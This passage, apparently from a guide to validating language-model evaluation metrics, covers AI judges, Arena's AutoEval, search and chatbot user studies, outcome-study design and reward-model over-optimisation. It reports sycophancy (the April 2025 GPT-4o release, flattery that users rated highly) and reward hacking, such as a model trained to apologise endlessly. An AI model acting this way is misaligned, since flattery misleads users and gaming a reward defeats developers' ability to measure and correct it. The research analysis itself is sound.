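The number of human labels this saves depends on the correlation r between the judge's verdicts and the human labels. With the best λ and unlimited AI verdicts, the tester needs 1 − r² times as many labels as without the judge. When the win rate is near 50% and the judge's errors are balanced, r is twice the agreement rate minus one, so 70% agreement gives an r of 0.4 and saves 16% of the labels. Under the same conditions, the correction from sensitivity and specificity needs (1 − r²)/r² times as many labels as without the judge.

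| Judge's agreement with the human labels | Labels needed with prediction-powered inference | Labels needed with the sensitivity correction |
|---|---|---|
| No judge | 1,000 | 1,000 |
| 70% | 840 | 5,250 |
| 80% | 640 | about 1,780 |
| 85% | 510 | about 1,040 |
| 90% | 360 | about 560 |

The best AI judge in Han and Kim's study agreed with single human votes about 70% of the time, so using it would save about one human vote in six. That saving is far smaller than you might expect from the price difference between AI and human verdicts.

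Prediction-powered inference is clearly better in the table, but it requires labels from the same population of prompts and answers as the test. Lee and colleagues show that it can become biased when the two populations differ, for instance when the labels come from last month's candidate and the test from this month's. The sensitivity correction stays unbiased in that case as long as the judge's two rates haven't changed. A tester with labels on the current candidate should use prediction-powered inference. A tester with only old labels can try the correction, but first needs a reason to believe that the judge's rates are the same for the new model as for the old ones.

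Florian Dorner, Vivian Nastl and Moritz Hardt proved a more general limit in *Limits to Scalable Evaluation at the Frontier* (2024). If the judge is no more accurate at a task than the model it evaluates, no method of removing the judge's bias can cut the number of human labels needed by more than half. Their result concerns tasks with correct answers, so it applies only loosely to matters of taste. It is most relevant to the newest models, which may be better than any available judge. A strong judge can save more labels when evaluating older or smaller models.

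### Arena's AutoEval scores

The most prominent use of AI votes to fill in for missing human votes is AutoEval, which Arena uses to score models that people haven't voted on yet. It relies on a reward model trained on millions of Arena's human votes. To score a new model, Arena takes real prompts and answers from its site, has the new model answer the same prompts, and uses the reward model to compare each new answer with the stored one. Each comparison gives a probability, so a slight preference counts as, say, 0.55 of a win instead of a full win, which would exaggerate small differences. Arena then combines these votes with the human votes on other models and computes ratings in the usual way, in under an hour.

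Arena tested the method by training a reward model on data up to the end of April 2026 and scoring models released afterwards. This is a good design because the reward model had never seen the answers it scored. The ranking correlation with the later human scores exceeded 0.98, and most AutoEval scores fell within the human scores' confidence intervals. Arena also says its reward model predicts votes 8–10% more accurately than AI judges such as GPT-5 and Gemini 3 Pro, though stronger judges have appeared since.

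A correlation of 0.98 can hide errors among close models, so results broken down by rating gap are more useful. Across more than 40 test models, AutoEval picked the better of two models over 90% of the time when their ratings differed by more than 10 points, and every time when they differed by more than 15. These gaps are small, since a 10-point lead means winning only 51.4% of votes. However, if the 90% covers every pair more than 10 points apart, it includes many easy pairs more than 15 points apart, where AutoEval made no errors. Its accuracy between 10 and 15 points could then be much lower than 90%. Arena treats models within five points as indistinguishable, because human votes can't separate them either.

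The test also held out later models rather than whole companies. Most of the new models probably came from companies whose earlier models were in the training votes, so the result doesn't show how AutoEval would treat a new company's model with an unfamiliar style. Arena could find out by retraining without the votes on one company's models. Arena also lists changing tastes as a difficulty, since a reward model trained on older votes may reward what people used to like.

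Arena labels AutoEval scores and updates them once enough people have voted. Anyone using the leaderboard as a human reference should remove models that still carry the label, especially if the metric being tested is itself a reward model trained on Arena's votes. It is also worth saving each AutoEval score before the update, because after a few dozen releases, the differences between the automatic and human scores, grouped by company, would show whether the reward model favours some model families over others.

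## Checking the metric against what users achieve

A metric can agree with people's opinions of answers and still favour models that don't help them. Three human targets are easy to confuse:

- **Choice** is which of two answers a person picks.
- **Satisfaction** is how the person feels after using the model.
- **Achievement** is what the person gets done, such as a program that runs or a correct decision about whether to see a doctor.

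Developers usually want to claim that a better score means a more useful model, but preference votes and expert ratings don't measure what users achieve. Arena's votes record which answer people choose. Someone who asks which tax form to file may choose the more confident of two answers, leave satisfied, and learn months later that the form was wrong. Hwang and colleagues list 12 benchmarks for long research reports that developers checked against human scores, but those scores reflect experts' opinions of the reports, not what readers later did with them. Search researchers also assumed for decades that better scores meant more useful systems before they tested this on people.

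### Higher scores that did not help searchers

Hersh, Turpin and colleagues (2000), in *Do Batch and User Evaluations Give the Same Results?*, compared an old method of ranking documents with a newer one called Okapi. On 14 topics from earlier years, Okapi's average precision was 81% higher. They then recruited 12 librarians and 12 graduate students and gave each six new topics, three with each method. On one topic, searchers had 20 minutes to find as many countries that import Cuban sugar as they could. Their score was the share of the known answers covered by the documents they saved.

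The average score was 0.33 with the old method and 0.39 with Okapi, a difference that wasn't statistically significant (p = 0.226). The entire difference came from the Cuban sugar topic. On another topic, Okapi's average precision was four times as high as the old method's, but the searchers did no better with it. On a third, Okapi's precision was less than half the old method's, and the searchers did no worse with it.

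This experiment is weak evidence that offline scores don't predict what users achieve, though people often cite it for that. On the six new topics, Okapi's offline advantage was only 17.6%, and the searchers' average score rose by almost the same amount, 18.2%. The experiment was too small to distinguish the searchers' gain from chance. The true effect on their score could have been anything from a loss of 0.04 to a gain of 0.16, by a rough calculation from the p-value. Hersh and colleagues call for more topics and more varied tasks.

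In a 2001 follow-up, Turpin and Hersh had people answer factual questions. *The Good and the Bad System*, by Al-Maskari, Sanderson and colleagues, reports average precision of 0.27 and 0.35 for the two systems, but users of the higher-scoring one didn't answer significantly more questions.

Turpin and Scholer (2006), in *User Performance Versus Precision Measures For Simple Search Tasks*, tested simpler tasks and much larger differences in list quality. They built artificial result lists with average precision from 0.55 to 0.95, and thirty people used them to search for 50 topics. List quality had no significant effect on how quickly people found one relevant document, and a small effect on how many they found in five minutes. This is stronger evidence than the first two studies provide, because it covers many more topics and a range of quality far wider than the gap between most competing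 systems.

### Large differences that did help

Allan, Carterette and Lewis (2005), in *When Will Information Retrieval Be “Good Enough”?*, also controlled the quality of the results. They took a good search system's output and corrected its mistakes at random until it reached a chosen level of bpref, a score that is 100% when everything relevant ranks first. Of the 33 people they hired, they excluded six from the analysis for misunderstanding the task. The answer to each topic was a list, such as the US states that hold caucuses instead of primaries.

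As bpref rose from 50% to 98%, the average time on a topic fell from 58 minutes to 40, and the share of correct answers found rose from 0.38 to 0.56. But the rate at which people found answers improved between 50% and 60% and again above 90%, and hardly changed in between. A developer who raised a system's bpref from 65% to 85% would have reported a large gain that brought users little benefit.

The exact shape of that curve is uncertain, because the lowest levels used only hard topics and the highest only easy ones, but Allan and colleagues saw the same trends when they analysed the two groups separately. They also found that people stopped too early. Even with nearly perfect results, the average participant believed the task was finished when about 40% of the answers were still missing.

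In 2008, Al-Maskari and colleagues compared three real search engines on 56 topics. For each topic, they picked the engines with the highest and lowest average precision and hid both behind the same interface. Fifty-six students had seven minutes per topic to save relevant documents. With the higher-scoring engine, they saved an average of 3.37 relevant documents instead of 2.21, typed fewer queries, found the first relevant document sooner and were more satisfied. The researchers then sorted the topics into four groups of 14 by the size of the gap between the engines.

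| Average precision, worse → better engine | Relevant documents saved | Satisfaction (1 to 4) |
|---|---|---|
| 0.05 → 0.47 | 3.16 → 5.00* | 2.21 → 2.35 |
| 0.04 → 0.19 | 2.18 → 4.08* | 2.20 → 2.70* |
| 0.07 → 0.12 | 1.87 → 2.49* | 1.72 → 2.31* |
| 0.02 → 0.03 | 1.61 → 1.98 | 2.04 → 2.29 |

An asterisk marks a difference that is significant at the 5% level. Achievement roughly followed the offline gap, but satisfaction did not, and the group with the largest gap had the smallest rise in satisfaction. Across all 112 combinations of topic and engine, satisfaction correlated at only 0.37 with the number of relevant documents saved and 0.12 with average precision. Satisfaction is therefore only loosely related to success, even though it is easier to collect.

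The design favoured a positive result in two ways. Al-Maskari and colleagues chose the best and worst engine separately for each topic, which creates larger gaps than a company would see when choosing one engine for every topic. They also counted a saved document only if TREC's assessors had marked it relevant, and those same judgments determined which engine was "better". When they counted everything the students had saved, students still saved more with the better engine overall (5.31 documents against 3.96), but the difference disappeared within the groups of 14 topics.

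### Asking searchers which results they prefer

Side-by-side comparisons can detect smaller differences. In *Do User Preferences and Evaluation Measures Line Up?*, Sanderson, Paramita and colleagues (2010) showed crowd workers two lists of ten search results and asked which they preferred for a stated purpose. They paid eight cents for five comparisons, and the whole study cost just under $60. One in five comparisons was a trap with an obviously wrong list. After they rejected 46 people who failed a trap, 296 remained.

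Most people preferred the list with the higher nDCG in 65% of comparisons and the other list in 27%, and people were evenly split in the rest. Many of the agreements came from easy comparisons, in which one list contained nothing relevant. People agreed with nDCG in 72% of those, compared with 58% when both lists contained something relevant. Precision at 10 did worse on these harder comparisons. Among the pairs it scored differently, people agreed with it only 49% of the time and preferred the other list 42% of the time.

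Clicks can also reveal preferences. Interleaving merges two rankings into one list and counts which ranking's documents people click. Sanderson and colleagues describe experiments in which it detected small changes that were not visible when each group of users saw only one ranking. Offline scores can also match people's opinions. Seven assessors at Google rated the first three results for 200 real queries, and the more relevant the results were, the more satisfied the assessors tended to be with the whole search session. In tests of systems that send people tweets on topics they follow, many offline scores correlated substantially with users' judgments of the tweets as they arrived.

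All of these results concern choice or satisfaction. Sanderson and colleagues warn that a preference between two lists does not show "whether users are more satisfied" or will do their tasks better. The same limit applies to a chatbot vote, which is nearly the same procedure.

### Why the search studies disagree

One reason is that people compensate for a poor system. In Smith and Kantor's 2008 study, *User Adaptation*, 36 people searched for good sources on 12 topics using what they believed was ordinary Google. For four of the topics, one group saw results that started at Google's 300th, a second group usually did, and a third saw normal results throughout. Smith and Kantor report that the two groups with degraded results found as many good sources as the third group in the same time. The first group typed more queries per minute, and both groups with degraded results were better at spotting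 the few good sources that appeared. In Turpin and Hersh's 2001 experiment, users of the weaker system also compensated, sending three times as many queries to answer the same number of questions.

People probably didn't compensate fully. Those who always started at the 300th result found about 0.6 fewer good sources per topic than the group with normal results, when the average was only 1.7. The standard error was 0.4, so the true loss could have been zero or more than half of what people normally find. A larger share of the sources they chose was also bad. People clearly worked differently, but the study was too small to show that they did equally well.

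If compensation hides the effect of better results, limiting what people can do should reveal it. *Human performance and retrieval precision revisited* (2010) reports that people's performance was strongly related to the precision of the results when tasks were tightly controlled and the interface allowed little interaction.

Whether a metric tracks what users achieve also depends on the task. Average precision counts every relevant document, but someone who needs only one gets no benefit from the rest. In Turpin and Scholer's experiment, the effect appeared only when people had to find many documents. Similarly, once the first page of results contains a good answer, improving the rest of that page may not help the user.

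Small studies explain much of the remaining disagreement. Al-Maskari and colleagues found no significant effect for the smallest gap they tested, although people saved 23% more relevant documents with the better engine (p = 0.11). With only 14 topics, a real gain of that size could easily go undetected.

People compensate for weak language models by asking again, correcting mistakes or checking elsewhere. A metric that scores one answer to one prompt doesn't measure that extra work. When the model's first reply is final, as in automatic emails to customers, nobody can compensate, so the answer's quality should matter more.

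### People working with language models

In *The RealHumanEval* (2024), Mozannar, Chen and colleagues had more than 200 programmers solve coding problems with help from different language models. Models with better benchmark scores made programmers more productive, but the gains were not proportional to the difference in scores. Programmers' preferences, measured by how often they used a model's suggestions, did not correlate with their performance. For this task, benchmarks run without people predicted programmers' performance better than the programmers' own preferences did.

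*ChatBench* (Chang, Anderson and Hofman, 2025) used 396 questions from a standard multiple-choice exam to compare how well two models answered alone with how well people answered after chatting with them. A model's accuracy when answering alone did not reliably predict the accuracy of people using it, and the gap between the strong model and the weak one was much smaller once people were involved. Users compensating for a model's mistakes would narrow the gap in this way, since they can ignore a bad answer when they already know a better one.

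In medicine, the gap between a model's own score and its users' success was much larger. Bean and colleagues (2025), in *Clinical Knowledge in LLMs Does Not Translate to Human Interactions*, randomly assigned 1,298 people in Britain to one of three language models or to a control group that used any sources they liked. Each person read descriptions of symptoms and had to name possible conditions and decide what to do, such as calling an ambulance or treating the problem at home.

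| | Models alone | People using the models |
|---|---|---|
| Named a relevant condition | 94.9% | under 34.5% |
| Chose the right course of action | 56.3% | under 44.2% |

People who used a model did no better than the control group on either measure. They often left out important details when describing the symptoms, and they didn't always act on the model's correct suggestions. Bean and colleagues also tried replacing the participants with simulated patients played by a language model, but the simulations did not predict real people's failures. This matters because simulated users are the obvious cheap substitute for an outcome study.

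The three models, GPT-4o, Llama 3 and Command R+, are old, and newer ones may ask better questions about symptoms, so the percentages are weak evidence about current chatbots. But the reason for the gap still applies. A metric that gives a model a complete, well-written question doesn't test whether the model can help someone who asks an incomplete one.

People are also poor judges of how much a model has helped them. In 2025 the evaluation group METR had 16 experienced programmers complete 246 tasks on their own software projects and decided at random whether they could use AI on each task. Tasks took 19% longer with AI, but afterwards the programmers believed it had made them 20% faster. AI coding tools have improved a lot since then, so the slowdown is out of date. But the programmers' estimates were off by 39 points, which is larger than many of the effects a tester would want to detect,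 so asking users whether a model saved them time can't replace timing them.

### When people prefer an answer that serves them worse

In these studies, users' preferences mostly did not match what they achieved. Flattery can lead users to prefer a model that helps them achieve less. Researchers call a model sycophantic if it tells people what they want to hear, for example by praising a bad plan.

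OpenAI released a sycophantic version of GPT-4o on 25 April 2025 and began to withdraw it three days later. In *Expanding on What We Missed with Sycophancy* (2025), OpenAI says that its automatic offline evaluations had looked good and that the small group of users in a trial seemed to like the new version. Some expert testers had said that the model's behaviour felt slightly off, but OpenAI had no release test for sycophancy and released the model because of the positive results. The evaluations agreed with users' reactions, so a tester who compared only those two would have considered the evaluations valid.

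*Sycophantic AI Decreases Prosocial Intentions and Promotes Dependence* (Cheng, Lee and colleagues, 2025) measured how flattery affects people. It found that 11 language models approved of users' actions 50% more often than other people did, including when users described manipulating or deceiving someone. In two experiments, 1,604 participants got either flattering or more critical responses about a personal conflict. Those who got flattery became more convinced that they were right and less willing to repair the relationship. They also rated the responses higher in quality, trusted the model more and were more willing to use it again.

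So flattery scored well on choice and satisfaction while apparently harming users. The harm is less certain than the preference, because Cheng and colleagues measured what people intended to do, not whether their relationships suffered. Some participants may also have been right about the conflict, in which case agreeing with them was good advice.

A tester can look for this gap using tasks with known answers and some users who start out wrong. Suppose half the users begin with a mistaken belief. A frank model corrects 60% of them and a flattering one corrects 30%, and neither misleads the users who began with the right answer. Then 80% of the frank model's users finish with the right answer, and 65% of the flattering model's do. If people vote 60 to 40 for the flattering model, a metric that predicts votes perfectly will score that model higher, even though more of its users finish with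 the wrong answer.

### Designing an outcome study

To test whether a metric predicts what users achieve, a tester can randomly assign each person one of two models that the metric scores differently, then compare what the two groups get done.

1. Choose two models whose gap on the metric is typical of the decisions it will inform, not a very strong one and a very weak one.
2. Write down the main outcome before collecting data, such as whether a program passes hidden tests within 30 minutes. With a dozen possible outcomes, one will probably favour the metric by chance.
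3. Assign people at random and hide the models' names from them and from anyone who marks their work.
4. Add a third group without either model, to show whether the models help at all.
5. Record time, number of prompts and use of other sources, because people may compensate for the weaker model by working harder.
6. Count everyone who was assigned to a model, including people who gave up. Leaving them out would flatter a model that frustrates its users.
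7. Ask for satisfaction at the end, then show each person answers from both models and ask which they prefer. The study then covers all three targets.

If the outcome is success or failure, and the success rates with the two models are p₁ and p₂, the number of people needed in each group is about

n = 7.84 × [p₁(1 − p₁) + p₂(1 − p₂)] / (p₁ − p₂)².

For the numbers below, we use the same 5% significance level and 80% power as before, and assume that 60% of people succeed with the weaker model.

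| Success with the better model | People per group |
|---|---|
| 80% | about 80 |
| 70% | about 350 |
| 65% | about 1,470 |
| 62% | about 9,300 |

For an outcome such as time, the sample size needed per group is n = 15.7/d², where d is the difference in means divided by the standard deviation. If times have a standard deviation of 20 minutes, detecting a four-minute saving takes about 390 people per group.

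Giving each person several tasks reduces these numbers, but not in proportion to the number of tasks, because someone who does well on one task tends to do well on the next. If the results of one person's tasks have a correlation of 0.2, giving each person six tasks doubles the number of task results needed (1 + 5 × 0.2 = 2). Detecting a rise from 60% to 65% then takes 490 people per group, or 980 in total. If each person instead does three tasks with each model, differences between people cancel out and about 390 people are enough. This design works well for short, separate tasks but badly if people learn something from the first model that helps them with the second, so half of them should start with each model.

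The tasks are also a sample. Suppose one model's advantage varies from task to task with a standard deviation of 10 points. With six tasks, the average advantage has a margin of error of at least eight points, however many people take part. With 60 tasks, that minimum falls to about 2.5 points. The experiment by Hersh and colleagues had this problem, since it used six topics and one of them produced the whole difference.

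One pair of models is also a weak test of a metric, because even a worthless metric would rank the more helpful model higher half the time. It would rank five separate pairs correctly only 1 time in 32. Testing several pairs makes outcome studies expensive, so it is sensible to run cheaper checks first and do an outcome study only for a metric that has passed them.

### What a null result can show

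A study that finds no significant difference may have been too small to detect one. Sakai points out that a statistically insignificant difference can still matter in practice. Suppose 350 people use each model, and 66% succeed with the one the metric prefers and 64% with the other. The 95% confidence interval for this two-point difference runs from about −5 to +9. The interval excludes the ten-point gain that the study was designed to detect, but it includes a five-point gain, which a developer might care about a great deal.

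To claim that two models are equally useful, the tester should decide before the test on the largest difference that would be too small to matter, then check that the whole confidence interval for the difference lies within that limit. With a limit of two points, this takes thousands of people per group. In the example above, 9,300 people per group would have given a margin of error of about 1.4 points.

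Even a precise null result can have several causes, which the other measurements help distinguish. If nearly everyone succeeded, including people without a model, the tasks were too easy. If success was equal but people with the lower-scoring model took longer or sent more prompts, the metric may have found a real difference that people overcame with extra effort, which is itself a drawback. If success, time and effort were all similar on tasks of reasonable difficulty, the difference in metric scores had no practical effect on those tasks.

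In that last case the metric could still predict votes accurately, and a developer who only wants to know which answers people will pick can keep using it. Advertising the higher score as evidence that the model is more useful would be a mistake. The result also applies only to the tasks, users and size of gap in the study. A difference that doesn't matter to programmers who can test their code might matter a lot to patients who can't check a diagnosis.

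## Checking what happens when the metric selects or trains models

The checks so far use answers that weren't produced to score well on the metric. But developers often use a metric to pick the answer a user sees or to train a new model, and both uses change the answers. *From Approximation to Emergence* (2026) describes this as a shift in the data, in which the optimised model writes different answers from the ones people gave feedback on. A metric can match people's preferences on the original answers but fail on the new ones.

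*Real-Time Aligned Reward Model beyond Semantics* (2026) describes a reward model that had accidentally learned to give high scores to answers containing apologies. The language model being trained with it learned to keep apologising until training collapsed. Validation on ordinary answers could easily miss this fault if few of them contain an apology, but training made apologies common. Flattery, described in the previous section, can spread the same way if a metric rewards it.

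### Picking the best of n answers

The simplest way to optimise against a metric is best-of-n selection, in which the model writes n answers to a prompt and the one with the highest metric score is kept. The model stays the same, so any change in quality comes from the selection.

Selecting answers with a metric can improve results when there are few to choose from and worsen them when there are more. Suppose a model has written four answers, and people like only the one with the second-highest score. Picking at random gives the good answer 25% of the time. Picking the higher-scoring of two random answers gives it in two of the six possible pairs, or 33% of the time. With three random answers, this falls to 25%. With all four, the top-scoring answer is always picked, so the good one never is.

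As n grows, the result depends on a smaller and smaller group of high-scoring answers. The winner comes from the metric's top 1% with probability 1 − 0.99ⁿ. The last column below gives the Kullback–Leibler (KL) divergence, a standard measure of how far the answers have moved from what the original model would write. For best-of-n, it is log n − (n − 1)/n.

| Answers per prompt (n) | Winner comes from the metric's top 1% | KL divergence |
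|---|---|---|
| 1 | 1% | 0 |
| 4 | 4% | 0.6 |
| 16 | 15% | 1.8 |
| 64 | 47% | 3.2 |
| 256 | 92% | 4.5 |

Suppose one answer in a hundred contains a trick that earns it a top score, although people dislike the answer. Such answers appear in about 2% of random pairs, so they can lower the metric's accuracy by at most two percentage points. But if users were shown the highest-scoring of 64 answers to each prompt, they would see the trick 47% of the time.

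In *Whether or Where?*, Gui, Shao and colleagues (2026) worked out when more selection helps, treating each score as the answer's true quality plus an error. If the errors follow a bell curve, higher scores keep pointing to better answers. If large errors are somewhat more common than that, the benefit of more selection levels off, but the selected answers stay better than average. The very highest scores mostly reflect luck only if huge errors are much more common than under a bell curve. Selection is then no better than a random choice, and can be worse if the errors are largest on bad answers. You can't tell which case applies from the metric's accuracy on ordinary pairs. In one simulated case where quality eventually fell, the metric still ordered 83% of pairs correctly.

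These failures were rare on real data. Gui and colleagues tested 13 reward models on five kinds of task with checkable answers, using a public collection with 32 answers per prompt. In 59 of the 65 combinations, the top-scoring eighth of answers was correct at least as often as the average answer. All six exceptions involved writing code. With the reward model Eurus-RM-7B, the share of correct programs peaked at n = 2 and fell 5.9 points by n = 32. Three other reward models lowered this share from the start, with the largest drop, 17 points, coming from InternLM2-7B.

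Ordinary accuracy on the same task, a simpler test, would have caught most of this. It predicted which combinations would benefit from a limit on n about as well as the new measure of top-scoring answers did. In the benchmark that supplied the data, InternLM2-7B chose the correct program over an incorrect one only 44% of the time, which is worse than guessing. Its average across the five tasks was 60%, so anyone who looked only at the average would have missed the problem.

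Gui and colleagues also used half of the data to choose a limit on n and the other half to test it. The limit raised correctness by about nine points in the six bad combinations, and by less than one point on average across all 65. But a test with 32 answers per prompt can't show what happens at 200, because a flaw that occurs in one answer in a thousand would rarely appear among 32.

### Over-optimisation curves

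In the best-known study of this pattern, Leo Gao, John Schulman and Jacob Hilton (2023) used a fixed "gold" reward model in place of people and optimised against weaker reward models trained on its preferences. *Revisiting scaling laws for reward optimization* (Aouad, El Gadarri and Farias, 2026) reports that the gold score first rose with the square root of the KL divergence, then levelled off or fell. According to the textbook *Deep Reinforcement Learning* (2026), this happens both with best-of-n selection and with reinforcement learning, which repeatedly adjusts a model to make high-scoring answers more likely.

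The pattern has since appeared with rubrics, which are lists of criteria for scoring an answer. In *Rubric Dropout* (2026), a model trained on medical questions reached a gold score of 31.2% after about 240 training steps. The gold score then declined, while the training metric kept rising to 72%.

More preference data delays the decline, but the benefit grows slowly. Aouad and colleagues trained reward models on between 600 and 300,000 comparisons and found that the best achievable gain grew roughly with the square root of the logarithm of that number. If that formula holds, going from 600 to 300,000 comparisons, a 500-fold increase, raises the gain by about 40%. A plain logarithm fitted nearly as well in several settings, so the exact formula is uncertain.

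High agreement doesn't prevent over-optimisation either. *Wasserstein Distributionally Robust Regret Optimization for Reinforcement Learning from Human Feedback* (2026) compared reward models that agreed with a gold model on 73.6%, 85.7% and 95.2% of pairs. Over-optimisation was most visible with the weakest reward model, but even at 85.7% agreement, several gold-score curves peaked and then flattened or fell.

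Gao's group and Aouad and colleagues both used another AI model to produce the gold score. Their studies give good evidence that quality can rise and then fall, but they can't show at what point people would start to dislike the answers. Aouad and colleagues list a test with human preferences as future work.

### Training nine models and letting people vote

*How to Evaluate Reward Models for RLHF* (Frick, Li and colleagues, 2024) used people's judgments to test which cheap measurements of a reward model predict how much people will like a language model trained with it through reinforcement learning from human feedback (RLHF). The resulting benchmark, Preference Proxy Evaluations, also supplied the data for the best-of-n tests by Gui and colleagues.

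Frick and colleagues had Meta's Llama-3.1-8B-Instruct write 16 answers to each of 8,000 prompts, and nine reward models scored all the answers. For each reward model and prompt, the top-scoring answer became the "chosen" one and the answer at a randomly selected rank became the "rejected" one. They then trained a separate copy of Llama on each reward model's pairs with direct preference optimisation (DPO), which makes the chosen answers more likely relative to the rejected ones. Everything except the reward model stayed the same.

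The nine trained models then ran on Chatbot Arena for six days in September 2024, alongside three unmodified Llama models. Visitors cast 12,190 votes without knowing which model was which. The table compares the resulting ratings with two measurements of each reward model on older Arena votes: its accuracy on single pairs, and the tau between its ranking of 20 well-known models and the human ranking.

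| Reward model | Accuracy on votes | Tau over 20 models | Arena rating after training |
|---|---|---|---|
| Athene-RM-70B | 66.6% | 0.82 | 1216 |
| Athene-RM-8B | 64.6% | 0.78 | 1209 |
| InternLM2-7B | 62.1% | 0.57 | 1204 |
| OffsetBias-8B | 59.1% | 0.52 | 1200 |
| ArmoRM-8B | 60.6% | 0.77 | 1189 |
| Skywork-Llama-8B | 62.4% | 0.72 | 1176 |
| Skywork-Gemma-27B | 56.6% | 0.84 | 1173 |
| InternLM2-20B | 61.0% | 0.56 | 1173 |
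| Nemotron-340B | 59.3% | 0.68 | 1172 |

The original Llama scored 1178. Four of the nine trained models scored slightly lower, though by less than the margin of error. The best one gained 38 points, which means it would win about 55% of votes against the original.

Accuracy on single pairs was the best predictor of these ratings, while the rank correlations predicted almost nothing. The correlation with the final rating, calculated from the table, is about 0.71 for accuracy and 0.06 for tau. The clearest example is Skywork-Gemma-27B, which ranked the 20 models better than any other reward model in the table but had the lowest accuracy on single pairs and didn't improve the model it trained.

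A metric that is good enough for a leaderboard may be too noisy to train with. When a reward model ranks 20 language models, its random errors on thousands of answers mostly cancel out. In training, the language model learns from each verdict, including the wrong ones. Each verdict also compares two answers by the same model, which usually differ less than answers by two different models.

Frick and colleagues also split the votes into categories such as coding, mathematics and hard prompts. A reward model's results in its weakest categories predicted the outcome better than its average did, with a correlation of up to 0.80 for accuracy. They suggest that training can exploit a weakness in any one area. But the votes don't always reveal such a weakness. InternLM2-7B preferred incorrect programs, yet the model trained with it ranked third in the table, 26 points above the original.

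Scores on RewardBench, the most widely used reward-model benchmark at the time, correlated negatively with the results. This doesn't show that RewardBench is harmful in general, because Frick and colleagues had picked popular reward models with high RewardBench scores. As with the top ten models on a leaderboard, such a narrow range of scores makes a correlation hard to detect. Developers may also have tuned their reward models to the benchmark.

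With only nine reward models, all these correlations are very uncertain. The 95% confidence interval runs from about 0.1 to 0.9 for accuracy and from −0.6 to 0.7 for tau. The correlation for accuracy also depends heavily on the two Athene models, which some of the same researchers had built, and falls from 0.71 to 0.28 without them. The advantage of the weakest category over the average is too small to establish with nine models.

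The experiment also used only one base model and one training method, DPO, which is offline: it learns from a fixed set of answers. The reward models scored only answers by the original Llama, not new ones by the trained copies, so training had little opportunity to exploit the reward models' flaws. Frick and colleagues warn that online methods, which score new answers throughout training, may lead to more over-optimisation and place different demands on a reward model.

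### Selecting is easier to predict than training

Malik, Pyatkin and colleagues (2025) tested both uses with *RewardBench 2*, a harder benchmark in which a reward model usually has to find the one correct answer among four. For best-of-n, they had 113 reward models each choose from 16 answers by the same language model. The correlation between benchmark scores and the quality of the chosen answers was 0.87. It was that high partly because the reward models varied so widely, but it is strong evidence that such a benchmark can separate good reward models from poor ones for this use.

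The training test used 17 reward models with proximal policy optimisation (PPO), an online method. Benchmark scores could roughly identify the weakest reward models but were uninformative above that level, where reward models scoring anywhere from 49.8 to 68.5 produced about equally good language models. Some high-scoring reward models did badly. Results dropped sharply when the reward model had been built from a different starting model than the one being trained, or had learned from different kinds of prompts.

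Malik and colleagues therefore advise developers to apply a top reward model's training recipe to their own model, instead of downloading that reward model. Their experiment probably understates over-optimisation, because they reported the best checkpoint from each training run, which hides any later drop in quality. They also measured quality with automatic benchmarks, so the results don't show which models people would have preferred.

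*R-Align* (Lai, Huang and colleagues, 2026) found an even sharper failure. It compared Qwen3-14B and RRM-32B, two AI judges that write out their reasons before giving a verdict. The two had nearly the same accuracy on three benchmarks, and each then supplied the rewards for training a copy of the same smaller model.

| | Qwen3-14B | RRM-32B |
|---|---|---|
| Accuracy on HelpSteer3 | 74.1% | 74.7% |
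| Accuracy on RewardBench 2 | 87.9% | 88.5% |
| Accuracy on Preference Proxy Evaluations | 65.2% | 65.1% |
| Correct verdicts with unsound reasons (HelpSteer3) | 40.0% | 59.0% |
| Effect on the trained model | Continued improvement | Collapse |

The reward rose steadily in both runs. Lai and colleagues attribute the difference to the result in the second-to-last row. In their example of an unsound reason, a judge compares replies to someone whose presentation went badly and correctly prefers the sympathetic one, but only because it has bullet points. A model trained on such verdicts could learn to add bullet points to everything.

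They propose counting a verdict as correct only if the reasons are sound too. Across all their judges, this stricter score had a correlation of 0.92 to 0.96 with the quality of the trained models, compared with 0.22 to 0.38 for ordinary accuracy. The gap depends mostly on RRM-32B. Without it, the printed results give correlations of 0.81 to 0.92 for the stricter score and 0.65 to 0.81 for accuracy. Accuracy was therefore a fair guide to the other six judges but did not identify the one that ruined its model, and avoiding such outcomes is the main reason to check.

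The stricter score needs independent confirmation, because Google's Gemini 3 Pro both wrote the reference reasons and checked whether each judge's reasons matched them, and because automatic benchmarks measured the outcomes. A judge's written reasons may also differ from what determined its verdict. The check still takes little extra work, since a tester can run it on pairs they have already collected.

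Another reason accuracy predicts training results poorly is that it counts all mistakes equally. According to *When Errors Can Be Beneficial* (2026), some wrong rankings do no harm in training and a few help. Weighting mistakes by the harm they do usually made accuracy correlate better with the trained model's performance, but the correlation could still be weak. No score on stored answers has yet proved a reliable substitute for trying the metric out.

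### When ranking accuracy and win rate part ways

Metrics that use a model's own probabilities have a related problem. In *Preference Learning Algorithms Do Not Learn Preference Rankings*, Chen, Malladi and colleagues (2024) trained Pythia 2.8B, a small open model, with DPO and tracked its ranking accuracy (how often it gives the preferred answer in a stored pair the higher probability). Throughout training, they also had GPT-4 judge the answers the model wrote.

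Early in training, ranking accuracy and the judged win rate rose together. As the model moved further from its starting point, ranking accuracy kept rising while the win rate fell. The loss on held-out pairs was still improving, so the usual warning sign of overfitting was absent.

A model can get better at ranking stored answers while its own answers get worse, because the metric doesn't measure what the model writes. Suppose training lowers the average log-probability per token from −1.1 to −1.6 for the preferred answer and from −1.4 to −2.4 for the rejected one. The margin improves from 0.3 to 0.8 even though both answers have become less likely. The model must now write other answers more often, and the margin doesn't show what those are.

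Chen and colleagues used one small model and an AI judge for this comparison, so the two measures will diverge at a different point in other setups. Their result supports using ranking accuracy to compare models close to a shared starting point. For a model that has changed a lot, the tester needs to look at new answers.

### Testing the answers that the metric picks

The most direct check is to collect human votes on answers the metric selected, while making the selection stronger in steps. For best-of-n, the tester has the current model write, say, 64 answers to each of several hundred prompts. The tester then takes the answer with the highest metric score from 1, 4, 16 and all 64 of them, and people compare these answers without knowing which is which. The average metric score of the selected answers always rises with n, but if the human win rate stops rising at 16, the tester can't justify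 a larger n.

Testing for a drop between neighbouring values of n takes fewer votes if people compare the metric's two choices directly. Suppose people prefer the metric's choice to a random answer 66% of the time at n = 16 and 61% at n = 64. Detecting that drop from two separate groups of votes takes about 1,450 votes in each group. If people instead see the two choices side by side, the n = 16 choice should win about 55% of the time, and about 675 votes are enough. For code or mathematics, where a program can mark every answer, the tester can calculate the whole curve from one set of answers without any votes.

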